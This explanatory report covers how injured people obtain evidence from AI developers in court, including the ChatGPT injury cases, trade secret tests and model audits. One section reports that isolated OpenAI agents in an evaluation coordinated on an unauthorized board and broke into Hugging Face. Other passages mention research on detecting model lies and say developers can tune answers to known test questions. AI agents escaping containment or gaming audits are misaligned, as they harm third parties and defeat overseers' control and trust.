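The largest group of injury claims is in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, joined 12 lawsuits from across the state into one proceeding, JCCP 5431, also called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Most claimants either say the chatbot harmed them or are relatives of people who died. The claimants who asked for coordination predicted "wide ranging discovery of terabytes of electronically stored data" and said the cases involved the same version of the same product.

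OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine, whose teenage son Adam died by suicide, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which sued over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself. Coordination spreads the cost of discovery across many families, and a document that one of them obtains is likely to help the others. It also caused a delay, because Judge Stephen Murphy paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file new discovery motions but still had to discuss their existing disagreements.

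The claimants will probably seek safety evaluations, red-teaming records and messages about product plans, according to a lawyer's commentary in National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court agrees that ChatGPT is not a product, the claimants could lose one reason for demanding evidence about alternative designs, but the safety evaluations would still be relevant to their negligence claims.

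The cases were still active on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By then, no order requiring OpenAI to produce its evaluations or records of its safety decisions seems to have become public, though one could be on the court's docket, unreported by the press.

A woman suing as Jane Doe asked for such records more directly. Her former boyfriend had stalked her for months with ChatGPT's help, according to *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), which her lawyers at Edelson PC filed in April. OpenAI's systems had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and shut it down. The company upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account the next day and apologised for the inconvenience.

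Doe knew this only because the man copied her into his emails with OpenAI. Otherwise, she would have had no reason to ask for the company's records of the decision. Her lawyers requested his complete chats, his account activity, OpenAI's internal messages about the flag and the reinstatement, and its records of the abuse report she filed in November 2025.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The logs help Doe judge the danger she is in. The article mentions no ruling on OpenAI's internal messages, which would show whether the company was careless.

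The chats could also correct mistakes in her own claims. Her application cited a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of violent plans. The law professor Eugene Volokh guessed in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the title referred to the man's theories about sleep apnoea in pregnancy. Volokh also worried that the court had cut off the man's access to ChatGPT without hearing from him. OpenAI raised the same objection on free speech grounds.

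Judges sometimes speed up discovery when evidence might disappear. In October 2026, a federal judge let Apple obtain some documents early in its trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI and called its concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken", according to *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* (Schliep, 2026). He also let Apple question three individuals and a company representative, according to *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). He granted only part of what Apple wanted.

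### When the chats become public

Material that lawyers exchange in discovery normally stays private until someone files it in court. The public then has a right to see it unless a judge seals it. OpenAI has favoured keeping users' conversations private while relying on them in its own defence. In November 2025 it argued that the Raine family had quoted "selective portions" of Adam's chats, and it submitted the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025).

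OpenAI lost a similar dispute on 3 December 2026, in lawsuits over the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed them in February. OpenAI had closed her first ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content without telling the police, and she had opened a second one. The province, a school district and individual claimants are suing the company. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of the chats and set 8 December as the date for filing the complaints publicly, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

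Corley found that a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate when the press had already published many of the conversations, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She allowed redactions of practical advice on making weapons but refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a troubled user who said she was underage.

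OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that stops certain providers from disclosing their users' messages. Email companies use it to refuse civil requests for someone else's correspondence. If it covered ChatGPT, people in Doe's position could struggle to get an attacker's chats from OpenAI. Corley held that the company had not shown that the Act applied, so OpenAI could still make a stronger argument in another case.

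It is not yet settled whether the victims will see OpenAI's internal records. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports the company's argument that it should not have the same duty as psychotherapists to warn the authorities about credible threats. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes its motion to dismiss a claim over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Most of the evidence for what OpenAI could have known is in its own files, and a judge may dismiss such a case before the claimants have read them.

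### Research that passes through lawyers

Privileged documents are exempt from discovery, however relevant they are. Lawyer-client privilege covers confidential communications made for the purpose of legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an evaluation found that a model gave dangerous dosing advice in 2 per cent of tests, the company cannot hide that result by copying a lawyer into an email about it, although it may be able to withhold the lawyer's view of what the result means.

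Companies decide which documents to withhold as privileged, and the other side sees only a list. In litigation over social media addiction, claimants' lawyers accused Meta of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", for attorney-client privilege. In September 2026 a federal judge ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The order did not establish that Meta had misused the privilege, and it is unclear whether the documents include research.

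Privilege also does not apply if a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, applied this exception to communications in which Meta's lawyers advised the company on its research into harm to teenagers.

AI developers could hire outside testers through their lawyers to try to keep the results privileged. The bank Capital One tried something similar after a 2019 data breach, when its law firm hired a security company to investigate. A federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned much the same investigation without any lawsuit. By that reasoning, OpenAI would find it hard to withhold the safety evaluations and dissenting reports it now requires before training, because it produces them as part of its ordinary work.

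### Who has seen the evidence on the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Redwood Research and OpenAI published reports at the same time, according to Fortune. METR needed records of what the agents did and wrote to each other to reach its findings, but it had no power to demand them because it is not a court or a regulator.

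More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, Axios reports. The request does not give them the right to see those documents, but it would make it difficult for OpenAI to explain a later loss as routine deletion. Axios also reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach.

A future claimant could quote the published reports to show that her case is plausible, the first thing a judge will consider. She would still need the underlying records to check OpenAI's account of why its isolation failed and who knew about the risk.

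Attorneys general are less likely than private claimants to need evidence they can only get by suing, because consumer protection laws commonly let them demand documents before they sue. Florida's attorney general announced in April that he would subpoena OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. On 14 October, eight other attorneys general each sued the company in their own state courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Injured people could benefit if those cases make internal documents public.

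### Do the copyright orders help injured people?

The New York orders do not bind judges in San Francisco or elsewhere, but their reasoning on privacy should still be persuasive. A court that accepts a protective order and the removal of names as adequate for 20 million strangers' chats will find it hard to call the same safeguards inadequate in an injury case. The orders' reasoning on relevance applies less well, because fair use is not an issue in injury cases.

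| Evidence | Why copyright plaintiffs want it | What an injured person could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | It may contain copies of their works | Showing that bad source material led to the answer, which is hard to prove |
| A broad sample of other users' chats | It bears on fair use | Estimating how often the system gives dangerous answers, and whether the company should have noticed |
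| One user's chats | They may show copied passages | Showing what the system told that person |
| Evaluations and safety decisions | Usually of little use | Showing what the company knew before release |

Even a huge random sample may be the wrong request in an injury case. Suppose one ChatGPT conversation in 100,000 is about a missed tablet. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200 such conversations. If the model gave dangerous advice in 3 in 10,000 of them, the sample would most likely contain no dangerous answers, and the company could present this as evidence of safety. The patient would do better with a keyword search for every conversation about missed doses. This resembles the method OpenAI proposed and the copyright plaintiffs rejected.

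The publishers could also afford 150 hours of searching and then a second attempt, which a single patient could not unless her lawyers were handling many similar cases or a judge made the company do the searching.

She might also have sued only the app company, which would leave the model developer outside the case. Courts protect outsiders from disclosure more than they protect parties, but not completely. In March 2025 a federal judge excused the news agency Reuters from giving its licensing agreement with Meta to authors who were suing OpenAI. The same week, a magistrate judge in the authors' case ordered Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify for six hours, because the authors said he had been responsible for training datasets when he worked at OpenAI.

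## How do courts protect trade secrets while using them as evidence?

Once a judge agrees that a developer's records are relevant, the developer will probably object that some of them are trade secrets. In US civil cases this objection usually restricts who may read the records but seldom keeps them out of the lawsuit. Claimants lose some of these disputes, mostly because they cannot explain exactly why they need a document they have never seen.

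### The recipe for a tyre

California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The California Court of Appeal explained what counts as an injustice in *Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1992). This test matters for AI lawsuits because many of the ChatGPT injury cases are in San Francisco.

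Lydia Rios died in 1988 when the tread came off one of her car's Firestone tyres. Her family asked for the tyre's specifications and for the recipes of its rubber compounds. Firestone claimed secrecy only for the recipes. The trial judge ordered the company to disclose them under a protective order, but the appeal court reversed this and set out three steps:

1. The company must prove that the information is a trade secret.
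2. The claimant must show, in specific terms, that the information is necessary to prove a material part of her case or to answer a defence, and that it is reasonable to think it essential to a fair result.
3. The company must then show what would be wrong with disclosure under a protective order. Either side may suggest a less intrusive alternative, but the company must show that it would not burden the claimant unduly and would keep the lawsuit just as fair.

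The family failed at the second step. Their expert had already concluded that the layers of the tyre had not stuck together properly. He thought the recipes could help him tell whether the design or the manufacturing was at fault, but he never explained why he could not reach an opinion without them, and in another case he had reached one using only specifications. The court held that being helpful is not enough to justify disclosing a secret, but it allowed the family to ask again if they could make the required showing.

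The judges contrasted this with a 1924 case about a worker whose flare exploded as he tried to use it. He was entitled to learn its chemical composition because he might have to prove that the mixture was dangerously explosive, which made the secret "the very crux of the matter". The California Court of Appeal has kept to this standard, and in *Knight v. Super. Ct* it faulted a trial judge for applying only the ordinary test for discovery.

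Texas has a nearly identical privilege, which its Supreme Court first interpreted in *In Re Continental General Tire, Inc* (1998). A truck with a burst tyre had crossed a highway and killed Dora Pratt and her passenger. Her heirs wanted the formula for the rubber that bonds a tyre's steel belts. The court followed California on the first two steps and also refused the request, because the heirs had offered almost no evidence that the formula would help prove a defect.

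California and Texas differ over what happens once a claimant has shown need. In California, the company must show why a protective order would not be good enough, so it loses if the judge is left in doubt. In Texas, the judge should ordinarily order disclosure under a protective order, but weighs the claimant's need against the possible harm from disclosure, and neither side has the burden of proof on that question.

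The Texas Supreme Court rejected both sides' more extreme arguments. The heirs argued that anyone who was not a competitor should get every relevant secret. Continental argued that no protective order was safe, since an expert who knew its formula would be in greater demand for other lawsuits and might leak it. The court answered that the rule created no absolute privilege, and found that federal courts took a similar view.

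Five years later, claimants in about 150 cases over Firestone tyres asked for the same kind of formula. The trial judge ordered disclosure to only three named lawyers and one expert, on paper that nobody could photocopy. The Texas Supreme Court still overturned the order in *In Re Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc* (2003), so strict protection does not make up for a weak explanation of need. A claimant must show how lacking the secret would create a real threat of an unjust result, though she need not show that she would lose without it. These claimants had said that they could prove the defect without the formula.

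The majority gave little guidance on what would be enough. Justice O'Neill, who agreed with the result, offered a more usable rule. A claimant needs a secret if she cannot get the information elsewhere or prove the point another way, if her expert would otherwise lack the facts to form an opinion, or if her lawyers could not properly cross-examine the company's witnesses without it. She cited a dispute between Coca-Cola and its bottlers over whether diet Coke was a separate product. The judge ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its formula because the question had to be settled by comparing the ingredients.

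The tyre formulas were poor evidence because the heat and pressure used in manufacturing change the ingredients. A test of the finished tyre shows more. Model weights also reveal little until someone runs the model. The tyre claimants could usually test a tyre without the maker's help, but a patient harmed by an app does not have the model, so it should be easier for her to show that she needs some way to run it.

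In the medication case, California's test would probably work out like this:

| Evidence | Is it a trade secret? | Can the patient show need? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of her conversation | Hard to argue, since she took part in it | Yes | Disclosure |
| The app's standing instructions | Probably | Yes, because they may have allowed it to answer dosing questions | Disclosure to lawyers and experts |
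| Test results on missed doses | Probably | Yes, because they show what the company knew | Disclosure to lawyers and experts |
| Training data | Probably | Only with some reason to blame it | Refusal, or a limited search |
| Weights | Yes | Not for reading them | Refusal, if she can test the model another way |

A company that is allowed to withhold a trade secret must also be careful what it tells the jury. The Texas Supreme Court thought it would be unfair for Firestone to argue that the claimants' case was weak because they did not know the formula. Making that argument would give the claimants a much better case for getting the formula. An app company that withheld its test results would run the same risk if it told the jury that the patient had no evidence of poor testing.

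### What a protective order can do

In *Raymond Handling Concepts Corp. v. Superior Court* (1995), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that judges have a lot of freedom over the terms of a protective order. Many orders sort documents into tiers. Both sides and their lawyers may read the less sensitive tier, while only outside lawyers and approved experts may read the rest. The trial judge in the Continental case chose a single, fairly open tier. The parties, their lawyers and their experts could all see the formula if they promised in writing to keep it confidential, and they had to return every document when the case ended.

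Letting only outsiders see the files makes most sense when the parties are competitors. The patient is not a competitor, but a judge may still keep her from reading the companies' files because she might talk about them. Her lawyers then have to decide whether to settle without telling her everything they know. Approving experts is harder in AI cases than in tyre cases because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Cen and colleagues list the shortage of independent experts as one of the main barriers to evidence.

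In software cases, source code is usually kept in a locked room. Michael Barr, an engineer who often testifies in such cases, writes in *Firmware Forensics* that named experts typically read the code there on a computer with no network connection, printer or removable storage. He also advises lawyers to ask for the company's list of known faults, which may be more useful than the code. The equivalent for an AI developer would be its records of failed tests and user complaints.

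A judge can also read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it. This works for a ten-page evaluation report but not for model weights or millions of lines of code, unless the judge appoints an expert to examine them.

Once a party files a document with the court or uses it at trial, keeping it secret requires sealing, which is harder to justify, as OpenAI found in the Tumbler Ridge cases.

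Some protective orders now also cover how lawyers use AI. If a lawyer pastes a rival's secret into a public chatbot, the chatbot's operator may store it or train on it. In a Colorado case described by the National Law Review, both sides agreed to ban uploads of confidential material to consumer AI tools. They allowed tools that rule out training on the material, prevent disclosure to third parties and permit complete deletion. The defendants also wanted the other side to seek their consent and amend the order before using any new tool. The magistrate judge accepted that the opacity of AI systems "changes the calculus when someone else's data is at stake", but refused the request because lawyers could check a new tool against the agreed criteria themselves.

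### Reading Toyota's code

The lawsuits over Toyota cars that allegedly accelerated on their own show what a claimant can gain from access to a tightly controlled trade secret, and how burdensome that access can be. In September 2007, Jean Bookout lost control of her 2005 Camry as she left a highway in Oklahoma. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota blamed driver error, and its lawyer suggested that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, according to slides by Koopman (2014), one of the claimants' experts.

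In lawsuits over sudden acceleration, Toyota at first wanted the experts reviewing its source code to view only a few lines at a time and erase them from their computers every evening, IEEE Spectrum reported. Those terms would have made it impossible to trace a fault through a large program. In 2011 the company agreed to reveal the code to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and said it was confident that the code would clear it. One of those lawyers expected the review to take up to a year and cost as much as $1.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011).

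The arrangement was strict but workable. *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (Barr, 2013) describes how Barr led seven engineers in a secure room in Maryland from January 2012. Guards stopped anyone from taking paper in or out, and visitors could not wear belts or watches (Safety Research & Strategies, 2013). The engineers could run parts of the software in a simulator, and tested their theories on real Camrys.

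Their most important findings for other cases are the ones that contradicted what Toyota had told an earlier reviewer. NASA had examined the code for US safety regulators and had not found a software cause. The trial slides by Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, list two errors in what it had been led to believe:

- NASA thought the main chip's memory had hardware that corrected errors. The 2005 Camry had none.
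- Toyota had told NASA that the software used at most 41 per cent of a memory area called the stack, which can corrupt other data if it overflows. Barr calculated 94 per cent.

Toyota also had no copy of the code on a second chip that was supposed to catch failures in the first. A supplier had written that code, and Barr's team reviewed it too. The app company in the medication case is in a similar position, because the most important part of its product belongs to someone else.

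Barr could not say with certainty which defect caused the crash, because restarting the car erased the evidence. He told the jury that the death of one software task more likely than not caused the crash, which is all a civil case requires. In October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Barr also credits the first round of expert reports with bringing about a settlement of more than a billion dollars over the cars' lost value.

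The code was not the only evidence that mattered. Bookout's lawyer said the verdict rested partly on a 150-foot skid mark, which suggested that she had been braking. An engineer whose company has since worked for several carmakers argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) that the expert evidence did not stand up to technical scrutiny. Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement because Barr's report of more than 800 pages is not public. They do have redacted testimony and slides, in which the suspect task appears only as "Task X".

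The review was affordable because hundreds of claims depended on the same software, an advantage that a single patient lacks.

### Secret software in criminal trials

Criminal defendants have often had less access to software than people suing over a car. Courts refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA analysis program, in 21 of 24 proceedings. Cen and colleagues found that the legal standard for scientific evidence did not explain the refusals. State courts that ask whether scientists generally accept a method refused in 12 of 13 cases, and state courts that also consider whether the method can be tested refused in all three of theirs.

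Part of the explanation is that judges gave a lot of weight to the developer's own account. Much of the evidence that satisfied the California court in *Chubbs* (2015) came from Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA software TrueAllele, had a financial interest in it and was testifying for the prosecution. The court also relied on the tyre case's test of necessity, which helped to keep the software's source code secret.

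In *Pickett* (2021), New Jersey's appeal judges let an independent expert examine the code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, before the hearing on whether its results could go to the jury, as the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) reports. In their opinion, published by New Jersey Courts, the judges noted that the state's Supreme Court had once ordered a breathalyser maker to disclose its code, and that outside reviewers had found significant errors in it. All three successful requests to examine TrueAllele's code relied on errors that reviewers had already found in comparable software.

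The most useful of those reviews concerned FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner used in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, courts denied defence experts access to its code even under a protective order. An expert read it in 2016 and found the undisclosed function that left out some of the DNA data.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the effect on 439 samples from the examiner's own validation study. The function was triggered in 104 of them (23.7 per cent). It skewed the results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. These findings don't show how many defendants the program harmed, since a skewed result may not have changed a verdict.

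According to Digital.NYC, the judge in that case, Valerie Caproni, later lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. The code had stayed secret while an expert examined it, and became public after the findings proved to matter to other people. Judges could do the same with an AI developer's safety tests.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge his risk score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court upheld his sentence because he could see the score and check the answers that went into it, and because studies had found the program reasonably accurate. It also required that judges who receive a COMPAS score be given a written warning, mentioning that the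 method is proprietary and that the scores rest on data about groups. The warning helps judges to be sceptical of a score, but it does not help a defendant find a mistake in it.

### Europe: the judge reads the secret

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive lets courts restrict access to documents and hearings, but at least one individual from each side and the lawyers must still have access. These rules apply to lawsuits over stolen secrets. In product liability cases, the new Product Liability Directive gives courts the power to protect confidential evidence and leaves the details to national law.

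The Court of Justice dealt with secrecy more directly in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused to give a woman in Austria a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitled her to meaningful information about the logic behind the decision, but the credit agency refused to disclose more, citing trade secrets.

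The court held that the agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, how it had used her data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests and decide how much she could see. National law could not automatically exclude access whenever a business secret was at stake.

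This partly solves the problem that defeated the Rios family, because a neutral person reads the secret before anyone has to explain exactly why it is needed. But the authority must be able to understand what it reads, and the claimant has to argue about a document she has not seen. The ruling concerns automated decisions about people, so it would not give the medication patient the app company's test results. She could still get a copy of her own conversation under data protection law, if the company had kept it.

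### A dead boy's last messages

AI companies have made some secrecy claims that did not arise in the older cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see his final messages because the company claimed they were confidential trade secrets. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, and no judge seems to have ruled publicly on the claim.

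The company's trade secret claim over the messages looks weak, because the boy wrote half of the conversation, read the other half, and could have shown it to anyone. The company would have a better claim over the hidden instructions that shaped the character. Even if the messages were secret, Florida's trade secret privilege gives way to reasonable necessity, and no other evidence seems more necessary to that lawsuit.

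The complaint over UnitedHealth's model for predicting how much care patients need describes a similar refusal. According to Cen and colleagues' summary of the complaint, patients and their doctors asked for the model's reports on the patients, and employees replied that the information was proprietary. A competitor would learn very little about how the model works from a report that influences one patient's care.

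### Training data and a law that requires publication

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, made a broader claim. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the datasets came from and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, finding that the company had not described its datasets specifically enough to show that they were trade secrets.

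Companies face the same requirement in lawsuits over injuries. The Texas Supreme Court wrote that a trade secret's owner must support a claim of privilege in detail. Those details may reveal part of an AI developer's secret, but a judge can usually read them in private.

xAI's objection is otherwise stronger than a defendant's would be. A protective order lets a patient's lawyers read a list of datasets without telling xAI's competitors, whereas a law requiring publication tells everyone. The pesticide ruling on Monsanto's data suggests that developers who submit information after such a law takes effect have a weak claim for compensation, but it did not decide whether the government can compel this kind of speech. Companies may also keep training data private for more than one reason. Meta's documents for its Llama 2 model said that it withheld the mix of data for competitive reasons, while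 the authors suing it alleged that it wanted to avoid scrutiny over copyright.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument for unusual secrecy is strongest for a model's weights. A judge can fine or jail someone who breaks a protective order, but cannot make everyone who has copied the weights delete them. Continental could have said the same about its rubber formula, but a leaked formula mostly harms its owner. Anyone with leaked weights can run the model and train away its safeguards, so if the model is good at cyberattacks, people outside the lawsuit would bear much of the risk.

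In the tyre cases, courts weigh the claimant's need against harm to the company, so a developer would have to ask the judge to also count harm to the public. That seems a fair request for the most capable models. The Texas Supreme Court gave extra weight to specific, factual reasons to expect a leak, so a developer should explain how one could happen under the proposed arrangement. An expert might memorise a recipe but not the billions of numbers that make up a model, and a guarded room without a network connection leaves few other ways to take them out.

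This argument does not apply to most of the evidence an injured person needs. A leaked log or test report on dosing questions might embarrass the company, but it would not let anyone run the model. But some tests of dangerous capabilities contain instructions that a judge should redact, for the same reason as the weapons advice in the Tumbler Ridge chats.

### When secrecy hides a danger

Protective orders can also hide a danger from people who could still avoid it. People injured by Firestone tyres had been suing since the early 1990s, but confidential settlements and protective orders kept much of what their lawyers learned from the public. Firestone did not recall 6.5 million tyres until August 2000, and US regulators eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths. Some of the claimants' lawyers also contributed to the delay. They knew of the pattern of tyre failures by 1996 but chose not to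 tell regulators, because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their cases.

A company can also keep a secret by settling. At the hearing in the 2003 tyre case, a judge asked Firestone's lawyer whether the company settled every time a trial court ordered it to produce its formula. The lawyer did not answer directly, but said that no one with personal knowledge had given evidence that the formula had ever been disclosed, according to a transcript from the Texas Supreme Court.

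Judges often seal evidence in product-defect cases. Reuters reported in 2019 that they had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest groups of federal product-defect cases from the previous 20 years, usually without explaining why.

Some states limit courts' power to keep evidence secret. A Florida law bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard. A Texas rule presumes that court records are open, and the presumption can extend to documents exchanged in discovery if they concern a probable danger to public health or safety. To seal such a record, a company must show that a specific and serious interest clearly outweighs the danger, and that nothing less restrictive would protect that interest. Continental argued that the rule would make public any secret important enough to help an injured claimant. The court disagreed, because a judge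 can count the existence of a trade secret as a reason for sealing.

Abolishing protective orders would also hurt claimants, because a company that expected every document to become public would fight every request, and a patient has less money for that fight than a developer. Judges can instead write exceptions into the order. In 1987 the Texas Supreme Court told a trial judge to let a man suing General Motors over a fuel fire share the company's documents with people bringing similar cases. An order in the medication case could let the patient's lawyers share test results with other claimants and with the FDA. Without that exception, the lawyers might learn that the app was still telling people to double their blood thinners but be unable to warn anyone.

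## Can a model be tested as evidence without being handed over?

A developer can let an injured person's expert run the model while the weights stay on the developer's own computers. For many claims this is enough, because the injured person needs to run the model more than she needs a copy of its weights. It helps less if the version that caused the harm no longer runs, or if nobody outside the company can check which version the expert tested.

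### Seven kinds of access

Cen and colleagues list seven things that an AI company has and a claimant usually lacks. In the medication case they would look like this:

| Kind of access | What it would mean for the patient |
|---|---|
| Model | Putting questions to the version that answered her, or examining its weights |
| Data | Searching the training data for outdated dosing tables |
| Documentation | Reading test reports and the reasons for letting the app answer dosing questions |
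| Logs | Reading her own conversation and other users' questions about missed doses |
| Expertise | Hiring people who understand language models and blood thinners |
| Compute | Paying for the processing power to repeat her question thousands of times |
| Infrastructure | Having software that sends the questions, stores the answers and grades them |

Lawyers argue mostly about the model and the data, but a patient who wins the right to query the model gains little if she cannot afford an expert or computing time.

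Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer that wants to keep its source code secret could instead offer design documents, internal test results and supervised testing. The claimant may find these harder to use, but the developer gives up something less sensitive.

Defendants sometimes offer evidence that doesn't replace what the claimant needs. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disabilities. To show a pattern, his lawyers need records of who applied, how the software scored them and who advanced. Workday agreed to produce a training dataset and suggested buying applicant data from other companies. Cen and colleagues point out that training data show what a model learned from, not how it treated real applicants. The employers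 that use the software told Mobley's lawyers to ask Workday for the applicant records, while Workday said the records belonged to the employers.

Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the substitution claim by experiment in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how many queries each probe could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see.

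In one task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe helped considerably, but access to the model's internals added little, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. In another task, the probe had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. It did better when it was also given the model's internal calculations.

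The last task was to detect lies by four large language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the models' internals averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes trained on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. More data therefore made up for most of the missing access. These results held only for the kind of lie the probes had trained on. On other kinds, even the probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

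The patient's main question is how often the app gives dangerous advice. Answering it is similar to measuring the gap between groups, so querying the model many times could replace inspecting it. Checking whether the company is honestly passing on the old version's answers is closer to detecting the swapped responses. That result comes from small models with five inputs, and Goyal and colleagues chose the swaps to be hard to spot. A written answer contains more information than a yes or no, so a patient's expert might do better than chance.

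### The three-part test in numbers

The first step of the test that Cen and colleagues propose asks whether the patient needs more evidence. She would probably pass it, since the companies will say that her screenshot shows a rare fluke. But if a judge thought the screenshot was enough to prove the defect, the test would end there and she would get no test records, even though a jury might have found them persuasive.

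The second step compares each request's benefit-to-risk ratio with that of the baseline, which here is permission to query the model. The figures below are invented.

| Request | Benefit | Risk | Benefit ÷ risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | 40 | 10 | 4 | Sets the baseline |
| Searching the test records | 60 | 12 | 5 | Passes |
| Copying the weights | 80 | 200 | 0.4 | Fails |

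Querying carries some risk because outsiders can use a model's answers to train an imitation of it. Risk combines the size of a loss with its likelihood, so the 200 for the weights could represent a 1 in 100 chance of losing 20,000. The weights have the largest benefit in the table but still fail.

The company can still offer a substitute if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as that of the patient's request. Suppose the app company offers a two-page summary of its tests, with a benefit of 30 and a risk of 3. The ratio is 10, twice that of the full records, but the patient could refuse the summary because it would not show how the company chose its test questions. A company that wants to disclose nothing can instead accept an adverse inference.

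Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the judge only needs to compare them. The test records pass because they are 1.5 times as useful as querying the model and only 1.2 times as risky. Even that comparison is hard, because the company knows the risk better than the judge does.

A patient could also get a request that fails the ratio test on its own to pass by bundling it with a stronger one. Suppose a search of the training data has a benefit of 20 and a risk of 8. Its ratio is 2.5, which fails. If the patient asks for it together with the test records, and the benefits and risks simply add up, the combined ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4, which passes. A judge would have to assess each item separately to prevent this.

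The test's biggest flaw is still that it measures benefit by the cost of equivalent access. If building a comparable model would cost 1,000 on the same scale, the ratio for the weights rises from 0.4 to 5, and the request passes. Cen and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that nobody can predict how likely a piece of evidence is to prove a claim, and they expect the company's right to offer an alternative to limit excessive requests. But in their example of a rejected job applicant, they weigh the "added evidentiary value" of a broader request. A judge would do better to use that value, even though estimating it involves guesswork.

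### What querying can and cannot show

With black-box access, auditors can only ask a model questions and read the answers. White-box access also gives them the weights, the internal calculations and the ability to train the model further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that querying alone has serious limits. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule out others without further assumptions. With queries alone, auditors also cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the answers without fixing the problem.

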